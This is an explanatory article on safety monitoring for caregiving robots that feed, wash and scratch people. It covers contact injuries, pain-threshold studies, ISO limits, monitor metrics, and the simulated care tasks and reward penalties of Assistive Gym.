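# Safety monitoring of caregiving robots that feed, bathe and scratch people

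## How caregiving robots touch people and what can go wrong

A caregiving robot physically helps a person with daily activities such as eating, washing or scratching an itch. It is usually a motorised arm mounted on a wheelchair, a table or a wheeled base, with a tool such as a spoon or washcloth at the end. The care recipient often has limited movement, sensation or speech because of a condition such as a spinal cord injury, stroke, multiple sclerosis or cerebral palsy. About a million adults with mobility limitations in the United States need help with eating, according to *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024), which describes a robot that places food inside the mouth.

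Research on feeding devices goes back to the 1970s. Most commercial models repeated fixed, hand-programmed movements, and few people kept using them. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) found only two still on sale, Obi and Neater Eater. Research robots use cameras to find the food and the mouth, and some choose their movements with a trained neural network. They are therefore useful to people who cannot lean forward to a spoon that always stops in the same place. Their movements are also harder to predict, so researchers have tried to add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot during the task and raises an alarm when something looks unsafe.

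### Three tasks, step by step

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a feeding episode. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, here one spoonful. The robot, a two-armed machine on wheels called the PR2, holds a bowl in one hand and a spoon in the other. The user clicks a button, a camera finds where the yogurt is highest, and the arm scoops there. A second button makes the robot wipe excess food off the spoon. After a third click, the user faces a camera on the robot's wrist and the software estimates the position and angle of the mouth. The arm moves the spoon in until the tip is 4 cm past the opening of the mouth, then pulls back.

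Each stage of a bite can injure the person in a different way. As the utensil rises, hot food can fall on the person's chest or lap. As it nears the face, an error of a few centimetres can send a spoon, or more dangerously a fork, into a cheek or an eye. The PR2 saved time by reusing the mouth position it had stored after the first successful bite, so the spoon could arrive in the wrong place if the person had slumped since then. At the lips, the utensil can press into the teeth or gums. Further in, it can hit the palate or throat, and food that arrives too fast or too far back can make the person choke. As the arm withdraws the spoon, a person with a strong bite reflex may clamp down on it. Direct evidence on these risks is scarce, partly because, as *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) points out, testing different ways of entering a real person's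 mouth is ethically difficult.

Before a robot can wash someone, it has to locate their body. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), the person lies in a hospital bed while software estimates their pose, and an operator corrects the estimate on a screen if needed. The robot then drives along the bed, reaches to just below the knee and wipes a stripe of shaving cream off the lower leg with a wet washcloth backed by a layer of foam. It follows the same steps to wipe the person's forearm or upper arm. The robot in *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) also rinses and dries the skin, and uses a thermal camera alongside an ordinary one to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart.

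A wrong pose estimate here can drive the tool into the elbow or pin the arm against the mattress. Even with a correct estimate, the rubbing that cleans skin also abrades it, and old or fragile skin can tear under a stroke that healthy skin tolerates. *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar trade-off in a small robot that drags fabric along a limb. Fastening two stiff fabrics more tightly around a test pipe cleaned it slightly better but increased friction until the robot got stuck. On an arm, such friction would pull on the skin and the joints beneath it.

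A robot can also injure a person's joints, because pushing on the hand or forearm turns the elbow and shoulder. How far one joint can safely turn depends on the positions of the others, and *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) includes this dependence in its simulator of caregiving tasks. A robot that checks each joint against one fixed limit can therefore force an arm into a painful pose even when every joint is within its limit.

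Scratching can injure a person even when the robot limits its force. In simulation, the robot moves a small tool to a random point on the person's right arm and makes short, limited-force strokes there. *Assistive VR Gym* (2020) counts 25 strokes near the itch as a success. The same force produces fifty times as much pressure through a tip of one square centimetre as through fifty square centimetres of washcloth. Because the strokes repeat on one spot, they may break the skin by the twentieth even if the first leaves no mark. The tool also has to cross the space in front of the person to reach the arm, and a detour or a sudden turn of the head can push its hard tip into an eye.

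### Why care recipients are at special risk

Many care recipients cannot turn away, push the robot's arm aside or say "stop" when a spoon presses too hard. All 13 people the *Feel the Bite* robot fed had limited movement of the head or neck, and nine could not lean forward to take a bite. Three had spasms and five had spasticity of the tongue. One participant preferred food placed on the left molars because a utensil pressing on the tongue could trigger a sensitive gag reflex.

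Loss of feeling matters more for washing than for eating, because a spinal cord injury in the neck usually leaves sensation in the face and mouth intact but can remove it from much of the arm. *RCareWorld* (2022), another simulator, has a bathing scenario in which a robot uses a sponge to wipe the upper arm of a woman with an injury at the fourth and fifth neck vertebrae. A real person with that injury might not notice the sponge pressing too hard, and then could not report it.

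Stop buttons help only people who can use them. *HAT* (2022), which presents a head-worn controller for robots, notes that ordinary joysticks require working hands. Park and colleagues addressed this problem on the PR2 robot. While the robot moves, the stop button fills the screen, so a click anywhere halts the arm, and users can click with a head or eye tracker. A loud, unexpected sound also makes the arm retract. Still, clicking takes time, and a person having a spasm may not be able to do it.

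Tremor also keeps moving the person's mouth or arm away from where the camera last detected it, and a spasm may move it toward the tool.

### Why stopping on touch does not work

Caregiving robots have to touch people to do their job. A common safeguard for industrial robots that share space with workers is to stop when they touch someone, which makes sense where contact is always a mistake. A bathing robot that followed this rule would stop as soon as its washcloth reached the skin, before it could clean anything.

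Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call a task contact-rich when it cannot succeed without sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Massaging a person fits this definition, but avoiding an obstacle does not. Their survey also explains why monitoring the robot's position is not enough. If a controller is set to move the tool to a point one centimetre below a hard surface, the tool never gets there and the motors push harder. The force grows while the position error stays small. Engineers therefore make the arm compliant, so that it gives way like a spring when something pushes back.

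*Feel the Bite* distinguishes four kinds of contact during a bite: an accidental collision outside the mouth, the person's tongue guiding the utensil, a spasm with the utensil inside the mouth, and the bite itself. Human caregivers respond to them differently. If a spasm throws the head forward as the spoon approaches, the caregiver pulls the spoon back. If the spoon is already in the mouth, the caregiver lets it move with the head, because holding it still or yanking it out could injure the person. The safe response to a spasm therefore depends on where the spoon is, and simply stopping the robot can be the wrong response.

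The researchers strapped 14 people without disabilities into a wheelchair, had an occupational therapist train them to imitate a care recipient with spasms, and had the robot feed them using four versions of its controller. The version that withdrew at any contact was the least satisfying. A version that recognised only bites, and otherwise kept moving toward its goal, pressed significantly harder during the imitated spasms than the versions that gave way.

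These ratings reflect perfect recognition, because the researchers told the robot which kind of contact was taking place. A classifier that identified the contact from a tenth of a second of camera and force data reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 on people it had not seen before. The score fell to 0.72 on data from the looser conditions of the wheelchair study. The classifier seems accurate enough to be useful, but not to be the only protection.

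A simpler compromise is to tolerate contact up to a limit. In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), the arm stays compliant while it transfers a bite and makes an emergency stop only when the measured force exceeds a set threshold. Safety then depends on the choice of threshold, which has to come from measurements on human bodies.

### Policies, and why they fail on unfamiliar input

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement from what the robot senses. In the Assistive Gym simulator, its input includes the positions of the arm's joints, the force at the tool and the location of the person's head or arm. Its output is a small change in the angle of each robot joint. The policy runs at every time step until the episode ends. Policies are usually neural networks, and engineers have two main ways of training them.

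Imitation learning trains a network on recorded demonstrations, which list what the robot sensed at each moment and how it moved next, until the network produces similar movements in similar situations. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (Tytarenko, 2024) used 250 feeding demonstrations that a person gave by steering a simulated arm. Some tasks are very hard to demonstrate this way, so the bathing and scratching recordings, 1,000 for each task, came from another trained program. The network is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise step by step into a short plan of movements. It is hard to calculate how probable such a plan is under the model, so the network gives no usable measure of confidence in it.

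Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to collect more of it. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. In Assistive Gym's feeding task, the reward goes up when the spoon nears the mouth and when food enters the mouth, and goes down for strong forces, spills and food that enters too fast. The policy learns to avoid a harm only if the reward contains a term for it, and this reward has no term for the temperature of the food.

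Both methods produce a network that works in situations resembling its training data. Tytarenko illustrates this limit with four paths to a goal. Two are in the training data, and a third is new but close enough to them that the policy still works. The fourth is far from the others, and there the policy makes wrong decisions and fails. Input that differs this much from the training data is called out-of-distribution, and the model's output for it is unreliable. Suppose every demonstration showed a person sitting upright, but today's user has slid sideways in the chair. The network will still produce a movement, because nothing in its design stops it from acting on unfamiliar input. If that movement is slightly wrong, the next input will be even less like the training data, and the errors can build up.

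*Assistive VR Gym* describes robot policies that were trained in simulation but failed to wash or scratch when real people wearing virtual-reality headsets took the place of the simulated person.

### Anomaly, task failure, unsafe deviation and harm

Writing on monitors often treats these four as one thing, and a good deal of confusion follows about what a monitor can catch.

An anomaly is an execution that is statistically unlike the normal ones the monitor learned from. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) defines it by comparison with past successful runs, without reference to danger. For example, if a plate smashes in the kitchen while the spoon is on its way but the bite still arrives as it should, the microphone records a very unusual sound even though nobody is at risk. To produce anomalies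 for *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), researchers asked participants to push the arm, make loud noises or refuse to open their mouths. Refusing to eat is hardly dangerous unless the robot ignores the refusal.

A task failure means that the robot did not do its job. For example, if yogurt slides off the spoon back into the bowl, the person gets an empty spoon, which is annoying but harmless. Success does not guarantee safety, though. In the *RCareWorld* simulator, the feeding task counts as successful if the spoon reaches its target near the mouth without dropping the food. This criterion includes no limit on force, although the simulator's criterion for bathing does.

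An unsafe deviation is a departure from the intended execution that will harm the person unless something interrupts it. For example, the person turns to answer a friend, and the spoon keeps moving to where their mouth was, now toward their cheek. One of the care recipients interviewed for *FEAST* worried about this situation. An alarm can help only in the moment after the deviation begins and before it causes harm.

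Harm is the injury itself, such as a cut to the gum from the spoon's edge. An alarm at this stage can limit the injury but cannot prevent it.

A robot can also hurt someone without any anomaly that its sensors can detect. If porridge is far too hot, the person can burn their tongue even though the arm follows its usual path, the forces are ordinary, and the spoon enters at the right angle. The PR2 monitored its deliveries with a camera, a microphone array, tactile skin, and sensors for force, joint position and motor current, none of which measures temperature. More training data from these sensors would not help the monitor detect hot food, because the data would include no temperature readings.

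The definition of normal also depends on who supplied the data. The 1,555 feeding executions in the 2017 study came from 24 people without disabilities, so a monitor trained on that data may well flag a user's everyday tremor as an anomaly.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

Most monitors give each episode a score, with higher scores for more suspicious episodes, and sound an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In a hypothetical set of ten spoonfuls, four are bad, meaning they would hurt the person if nothing intervened, and the other six count as normal.

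| Spoonful | What happened | Bad? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spoon heads for the cheek after the person turns | yes | 90 |
| 2 | Spoon pushes against the teeth | yes | 80 |
| 3 | Plate smashes in the kitchen, bite goes well | no | 70 |
| 4 | Spoon goes in too deep | yes | 60 |
| 5 | Person laughs, robot waits, bite goes well | no | 50 |
| 6 | Person takes the bite slowly | no | 40 |
| 7 | Porridge is far too hot | yes | 35 |
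| 8, 9, 10 | Ordinary bites | no | 30, 20, 10 |

With the threshold at 55, the alarm sounds for spoonfuls 1 to 4. Three of these are among the four bad episodes, so the true positive rate, the share of bad episodes that raise an alarm, is 75%. The other is the smashed plate, one of six normal episodes, so the false positive rate is about 17%. Lowering the threshold can raise one or both rates but can't reduce either.

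AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad episode scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, four bad and six normal spoonfuls make 24 pairs. If the bad spoonful scores higher in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

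FPR@TPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of bad episodes. With only four bad spoonfuls, this means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to 35 to include the hot porridge. Harmless spoonfuls 3, 5 and 6 then raise alarms too, and the false positive rate is 50%. At that rate, the robot would stop needlessly about fifteen times in a meal of thirty harmless bites. Without the porridge, FPR@TPR95 would be 17% and AUROC 0.94, so a single kind of danger that the sensors barely register can decide whether a monitor looks usable. The figures therefore depend heavily on which bad episodes the researchers chose to include.

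Concern about false alarms can lead researchers to limit a robot's safety systems. When Park and colleagues tested the PR2 with eight people with motor impairments, they made its anomaly detector less sensitive so that it would not interrupt the study, and relied on an experimenter ready to press a stop button. They had also switched off the arm's response to its tactile skin in case the skin registered false contacts.

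Neither measure accounts for time unless the researcher builds it in. Tytarenko cuts each episode off at 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 and 100% of the maximum length and calculates both measures at every cut. The early cuts matter most when a robot is moving a spoon toward someone's face, because a monitor that becomes accurate only at the full length can't give a reliable warning until the bite is over.

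## Measurements of pain and injury, and the limits drawn from them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the best-known numerical limits on contact between robots and people in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for factory robots that share space with workers. It gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each of 29 points on the body.

The pressure limits draw on experiments at the University of Mainz that measured when pressing starts to hurt. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for measuring pain rather than injury. Nobody has accurate data on where mild injury begins, partly because finding out would mean injuring volunteers. Pain should also begin at a lower pressure than injury, so a press that doesn't hurt should be safe from causing injury.

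Other researchers have struck pig tissue to see when it breaks. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) object in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* that such tests cannot show how a conscious person would react.

### Pressing on volunteers until it hurts

The 2019 study tested 90 healthy Korean men aged 20 to 50. A motor pushed a contact plate of 1.96 cm² into the skin at 1 mm per second, and each man pressed a button when the pressure became painful. The researchers compared this threshold to half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. They tested 15 sites on the body, three times each. Average thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. The differences between individual men were far larger, with averages on the neck muscle ranging from 24 to 447 N/cm².

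Han and colleagues tested 40 healthy men in their twenties at all 29 points. An operator turned a hand wheel to press a probe slowly against the body part, while a cushion behind the body part kept it from moving away. This imitates clamping, as when a robot pins an arm against a mattress. The researchers used a small hard probe to find the painful pressure and a wide rubber one to find the painful force. Each man reported when the pressing first became painful and when he could bear no more. The table gives the results for six of the points beside the ISO limits.

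| Point | Force: pain starts (N) | Force: most he can bear (N) | ISO force limit (N) | Pressure: pain starts (N/cm²) | Pressure: most he can bear (N/cm²) | ISO pressure limit (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 36 | 110 | 65 | 23 | 118 | 110 |
| Forehead | 111 | 413 | 130 | 61 | 292 | 130 |
| Neck muscle | 57 | 226 | 150 | 73 | 412 | 140 |
| Upper arm muscle | 59 | 307 | 150 | 61 | 387 | 190 |
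| Forearm muscle | 45 | 236 | 160 | 70 | 346 | 180 |
| Shin | 94 | 384 | 130 | 87 | 341 | 220 |

The measured values are third quartiles, which Han and colleagues chose because ISO/TS 15066 treats them as representative. A third quartile is not a cautious choice, because three-quarters of the men's thresholds are at or below it. At 45 N on the forearm, about three in four of the men already felt pain.

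Even so, the ISO pressure limit was higher than the measured start of pain at all 29 points. This may be partly because the studies defined pain differently. Han and colleagues looked for the first mild pain, whereas Park and colleagues accepted 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale. On the forehead, the third quartile was 61 N/cm² in Han's later study and 124 in Park's, which is close to the ISO limit of 130. The two studies also used different probes. A pain threshold therefore depends partly on the instructions and the equipment, and a designer who takes one from a table should check both.

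Few of the men had more than brief marks on their skin. Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 photographs, which mostly showed dents and redness that faded within minutes or hours, plus four scratches. In the later study, a specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment, even though every man had endured as much pain as he could bear. Han and colleagues conclude that factories could base their limits on the most pain a person can bear, which would let robots work faster. That argument doesn't apply to care, where a feeding robot touches the person at every bite.

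Researchers test impacts, such as a moving spoon hitting a cheek, separately from slow presses. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum into the upper arms and thighs of 37 healthy men aged 19 to 32, starting at 0.8 metres per second and raising the speed in small steps until each man reported pain. A wedge with a rounded edge usually hurt at a lower force than a wide cylinder did, so the researchers doubt that one force limit per body part is enough. On average, the force peaked 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact began. The researchers also tried to record pressure, but the sensor film gave no reliable values during such short contacts.

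### Force against pressure

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, p = F/A. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The areas below are assumptions based on tools that a caregiving robot might hold.

| What touches the skin | Contact area | Average pressure at 10 N |
|---|---|---|
| Washcloth lying flat, 10 cm × 5 cm | 50 cm² | 0.2 N/cm² |
| Edge of a spoon, 3 cm × 1 mm | 0.3 cm² | 33 N/cm² |
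| Narrow scratching tip, 5 mm × 2 mm | 0.1 cm² | 100 N/cm² |
| Four fork tines, 0.5 mm² each | 0.02 cm² | 500 N/cm² |

On the forearm, the washcloth's pressure stays far below every threshold. The scratching tip exerts 500 times as much pressure, which exceeds the 70 N/cm² at which most of the young men felt pain but stays within the ISO limit of 180 N/cm². The fork exceeds the highest pressure limit that ISO/TS 15066 gives for any point on the body, 300 N/cm² on the pad of the index finger.

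A robot has to respect both limits, so the most force it may apply is the force limit or the pressure limit times the contact area, whichever is smaller. For the forearm muscle, the two ISO limits allow the same force at a contact area of 160/180, or about 0.9 cm². The washcloth's contact area is larger than that, so the force limit applies and it may press with up to 160 N, while the smaller scratching tip is held to 18 N by the pressure limit. If the designer uses the thresholds at which pain starts instead of the ISO limits, the maximum falls to 45 N for the washcloth and 7 N for the scratching tip.

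A force sensor in the robot's wrist reads 10 N in all four cases. If the cloth slips and the hard corner of its holder digs in, the force can stay the same while the pressure rises many times. A monitor that measures only total force will miss this unless it also has information about which tool the robot holds and how the tool lies on the skin.

Han and colleagues considered a third measure in their clamping study, the energy the probe delivers per unit of contact area. This energy is the force added up over the distance the probe travels, and forensic scientists associate the measure with bruising. In most cases the men's results varied least when expressed as force, so the researchers preferred force and pressure as safety criteria.

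### People and body parts missing from the data

All 167 volunteers in these three studies were men aged 50 or younger. The clamping study excluded anyone with diabetes, a history of stroke, a disease of the nerves, muscles or joints, or abnormal sensation. These are many of the reasons people need help with eating or washing.

The face is almost as poorly covered. Its only points are the forehead, the temple and the muscle that closes the jaw. The ISO pressure limit for the jaw muscle, 110 N/cm², looks high because it is just below 118 N/cm², the most the young men could bear. Park and colleagues left out the whole face except the forehead to avoid damaging its thin skin. None of the 29 points is on the lips, gums, tongue, palate or throat. The points on the neck are a muscle and a vertebra at the back, so their limits give no guidance on pressure against the windpipe.

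Washing and scratching also involve sliding contact, which the pain studies deliberately avoided. The probe pressed straight down, and Han and colleagues designed theirs not to slide. A sliding washcloth can abrade skin at a pressure that would be painless if the cloth stayed still.

The assumption that pain comes before injury may be wrong for frail skin. It is plausible for a healthy man of 25, whose skin dents and recovers, but thin, dry skin on an old person's arm might tear before the pressure becomes painful. People with no feeling in the arm have no pain threshold there to measure.

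When a spastic muscle tightens against the robot, the force can rise even if the robot moves no further. The clamping study did not test this, because it held each body part still with the muscles relaxed.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that acceptable limits depend on the person and the situation. Contact near a premature baby's head or airway, for example, would need evidence specific to that vulnerability. They also say that clamping, sharp edges and contact through a tool need criteria beyond those for blunt contact. They propose a safety margin, 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the limit for that context. A positive margin means that the contact is within the limit. For a spoon pressing with 6 N, the margin is 0.91 if the limit is the ISO value for the jaw, 0.4 if it is 10 N, and −0.2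 if a sore gum can take only 5 N. The margin is only reliable if the limit is accurate, and nobody knows the limit for a sore gum.

### The 10 N figure

Researchers working on assistive robots often treat 10 N as the point where contact becomes too strong. Assistive Gym, for example, lowers the robot's reward when the tool presses harder than that. The figure is probably a cautious round number rather than a measured threshold. It is not in the ISO table, where force limits run from 65 N at the jaw to 220 N at the thigh, and it doesn't match the clamping study, where the third quartile of the force at which pain began ranged from 33 N on the chest muscle to 157 N on a fingertip.

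A limit of 10 N mostly prevents pain in healthy young men when the tool is wide and soft. At the most sensitive point in the clamping study, pain began at 23.7 N on average, but the standard deviation was 16.7 N, so some of the men may have felt pain below 10 N. With a narrow tip, 10 N is painful for most of them, as the forearm example shows.

A limit on force at the tool also does not account for the joints. If the robot pushes sideways on the wrist with 10 N, about 30 cm from the elbow, it applies a torque of 3 N·m to the elbow. A healthy person resists that easily, but for someone with a stiff or partly dislocated joint, the harm depends on how far the joint has already turned. Pain studies on clamped limbs do not measure this.

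These measurements do not support a force limit of 10 N, or any other figure, for frail skin, spasticity or the inside of the mouth. A simulated policy that stays below 10 N has met a design target, but its developers cannot conclude that a real care recipient would be unharmed.

### How hard human caregivers press

Another way to choose a limit is to measure what skilled caregivers do. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31, who sat on a stool. The clinicians used a wet wipe and wore gloves with 65 pressure-sensitive pads each. They washed with mild pressure in some recordings and strong pressure in others, and decided for themselves what "mild" and "strong" meant.

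Mild wiping was so light that in several cases the readings fell below 0.04 N, the smallest force the sensors can detect, and the researchers could hardly tell the signal from noise. If every pad on a glove stayed under that level, the pads together carried less than 2.6 N. This ceiling is rough because some force can pass between the pads, but it suggests that a robot pressing with 10 N could be wiping several times harder than a gentle clinician.

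Steadying the person took more force than wiping. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high readings came from the hand that supported the body. An adult's arm weighs roughly 3 to 4 kg, so lifting it by the wrist takes more than 10 N even though the shoulder carries part of the weight. Wiping and supporting therefore need separate limits, because a robot with a single 10 N cap on all contact could not raise an arm to wash under it.

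The researchers then replayed a back wash on a mannequin, using a soft robot hand that wore the same kind of glove. When the robot only copied the movement, it pressed much harder than the clinician had and shook the mannequin. A second version moved the arm in or out until the total pressure roughly matched the recording. This worked better, but friction sometimes curled the fingers under. The curled hand could not reach the target pressure, so the controller could keep driving the arm further into the mannequin. The researchers added a time limit to stop this. A monitor that triggers only on a high pressure reading could miss this failure, because the reading stays low while the arm pushes harder.

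These recordings are of limited use for setting safety thresholds. The gloves could not separate direct pressure from friction, and the six people were young and healthy. The dataset contains one recording of face washing, with mild pressure. It contains none of feeding, so it cannot show how hard a spoon presses on the lip or tongue when a caregiver feeds someone.

### Which standards apply to a caregiving robot

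The limits by body part come from standards that do not cover caregiving robots. In February 2025, ISO published a revised first part of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, which excludes medical and healthcare robots (ISO, 2025). The revision incorporates the formerly separate ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. Caregiving researchers can still use the limits, but ISO intended them for workers.

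ISO 13482 is the closer match, since its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, that edition paid too little attention to the hazards of each type of robot because people had little experience of such robots in real use in 2014. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained in place. Intertek, a testing company, advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" on its page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which is weak evidence that the second edition has been published or soon will be.

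The new edition covers service robots in general, at home and at work. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has clauses on collisions, physical contact between people and robots, and force control. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the manufacturer has to work out what is acceptable for the robot and its users. The draft also requires anyone using figures from two older standards it cites to consider whether those figures suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children. The same caution would make sense for the pain thresholds.

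The draft does not apply to robots that are medical devices. A feeding robot for people with paralysis may well be one, in which case neither ISO 10218 nor the new ISO 13482 covers it. Ahn and Moon (2023), in *A Study on Standardization for Care Robot Safety*, describe this gap and propose a Korean standard for care robots. Under this standard, a feeding robot would have to pass tests of impact energy, static load and durability, but the paper gives no maximum force. Ahn and Moon also list the user losing track of what the robot is doing as a hazard, and require a red emergency stop within easy reach.

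ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes how to measure a robot's contact force and pressure using an instrument that stands in for a body part. Other documents set the limits. ISO is also developing ISO 25874, a standard for safety requirements that industrial and service robots have in common, which was a working draft in April 2026.

### Law in the European Union and the United States

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 covers caregiving robots sold as ordinary machinery. Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace it in January 2027. ISO's 2024 draft has an annex for each of these two laws, linking the draft's clauses to the legal requirements. The Medical Device Regulation applies if the manufacturer intends the robot to compensate for a disability. For systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act will add duties such as event logging and human oversight once those duties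 take effect.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts eating aids with a medical purpose in its lowest risk class and generally exempts them from review before sale. A robot that uses a neural network to choose its own movements may fall outside that exemption because it works so differently from an adapted spoon.

None of these laws specifically requires a runtime monitor. A manufacturer must reduce the device's risks but can choose how, such as with a soft spoon, a weak motor or a fixed force limit.

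## Simulated assistance in Assistive Gym and its successors

A reinforcement learning policy begins by moving a robot more or less at random, which is unsafe around a care recipient, so researchers train it on a simulated person. Assistive Gym, the free simulator that Erickson and colleagues released in 2019, has six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, feeding, giving a drink, pulling a hospital gown's sleeve up an arm, and lifting a dangling arm back onto a bed. It includes four commercial robots, the PR2, Jaco, Baxter and Sawyer.

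The simulator runs on PyBullet, a physics engine. Such a program repeatedly calculates how objects will move over the next short interval, given their weights, joints, motors and points of contact.

### The simulated person

The simulated person has 40 joints that the software can drive, in the head, torso, arms, waist and legs. The male and female versions are both of average size and weight, and researchers can change their measurements in the code. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one of the two at random and gives that person one of three limitations.

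The first is a tremor in the head or arm, which follows the formula qₜ = q̄ + ε(−1)^(t mod 2), where q̄ is the joint angle the person is trying to hold, t counts the time steps, and ε is a random angle between 0 and 20° that stays the same throughout the episode. If ε is 10° and the person is trying to hold their elbow at 90°, the joint's target angle alternates between 100° and 80° at each step. At ten steps a second, that makes five full shakes a second.

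The simulator models weakness by multiplying every joint's maximum torque by a random number β between 0.25 and 1. It models limited range of motion by multiplying every joint's limits by a random number γ between 0.5 and 1, so an elbow that normally bends 140° might stop at 70°.

The simulated people have simpler impairments than most care recipients. Someone with multiple sclerosis may have tremor, weakness and stiff joints at once, but the simulator gives each person only one of the three. The tremor never varies, and even the weakest person keeps a quarter of normal strength. None of the three limitations reproduces spasms, a bite reflex or a loss of feeling.

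Limits on single joints still allow some impossible poses, so Assistive Gym also checks each arm at every step with a small neural network. Other researchers had trained this network on motion-capture recordings to tell possible arm poses from impossible ones. The factor γ changes only the fixed limits, so the network's check is the same for a stiff shoulder as for a healthy one.

### What the robot senses and how it learns

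The policy's input includes the tool's position and orientation, the robot's joint angles and the forces at the tool. For washing, it also includes the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist; for feeding, it includes the position and angle of the head. The simulator supplies all of this directly, whereas a real robot would have to estimate the person's position from a camera or a pressure-sensing mat. The policy gets no force reading from the rest of the robot's arm, so its input does not change if the robot's elbow comes to rest on the person's chest.

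The policy chooses a new movement every 0.1 seconds, and an episode has 200 of these steps, or 20 seconds in all.

Erickson and colleagues trained a separate policy for each robot and task using proximal policy optimization, a common method that improves a policy through many small changes. Each policy was trained for ten million steps, or 50,000 episodes, equivalent to more than eleven days of continuous care. With 36 simulations running in parallel, scratching took two hours to train and drinking took 19. Dressing took about six days because the computer had to simulate the cloth. The researchers trained every policy three times from different random starting points and kept the best.

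### The penalties for rough care

The reward at each step has two parts. One is for progress with the task, such as moving the spoon nearer to the mouth. The other, which Erickson and colleagues call the human preference reward, is a sum of penalties:

r_H(s) = −Σ αᵢ ωᵢ Cᵢ(s)

Each C is a penalty that the simulator calculates from the current state s, and each ω is the weight given to that penalty. Each α is 1 if the penalty applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't.

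| Cost | What it penalises | Weight ω |
|---|---|---|
| C_v | Moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| C_f | Force on the person away from the target | 0.01 |
| C_hf | Force above 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
| C_fd | Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| C_fdv | Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1.0 |
| C_d | Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| C_p | High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

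The paper gives an equation for only one of these costs, C_v = ‖v_L‖ + ‖v_R‖, the sum of the left and right tool speeds. For a robot with one arm, the two speeds are equal, so its speed counts twice. The paper describes the other costs in words and leaves their equations to the source code. The example below assumes that force costs are in newtons. The penalty could apply to the whole force once it passes 10 N or only to the part above 10 N, so the example covers both cases.

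| | Gentle scratch | Forceful scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the itch | 3 N | 30 N |
| Speed of the tool | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Speed penalty | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Force penalty, whole force | 0 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
| Force penalty, excess only | 0 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| Total for one step | 0.05 | 1.55 or 1.05 |

The forceful scratch therefore receives a penalty 20 to 30 times as large as the gentle one, but a scratch at 9 N is penalized no more than one at 3 N. A force of 9 N through a 0.1 cm² tip produces a pressure of 90 N/cm², which most of the young men in the clamping study would have found painful on the forearm.

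The weights also penalize force less when the tool presses somewhere other than the itch. If the tool misses the arm and pushes into the neck with 30 N, the penalty is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 per step, less than a third of the penalty for pressing equally hard on the itch. This penalty does not depend on which part of the body the robot hits, so the same force is penalized equally on an eye and a thigh.

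### How well the first policies worked

Erickson and colleagues ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. In one set of tests, the simulated person tried to hold still. In the other, a second neural network moved the person's arm or head. The researchers trained this network together with the robot's policy and gave both the same reward, so the simulated person learned to help. For example, the person turned their arm over so that the Jaco could reach an itch on the underside.

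The table gives the success rate of whichever robot earned the highest average reward.

| Task | Person holding still | Person trained to cooperate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 54% | 68% | 14 |
| Bathing | 24% | 81% | 57 |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% | 11 |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% | 7 |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% | 63 |
| Arm lifting | 8% | not tested | |

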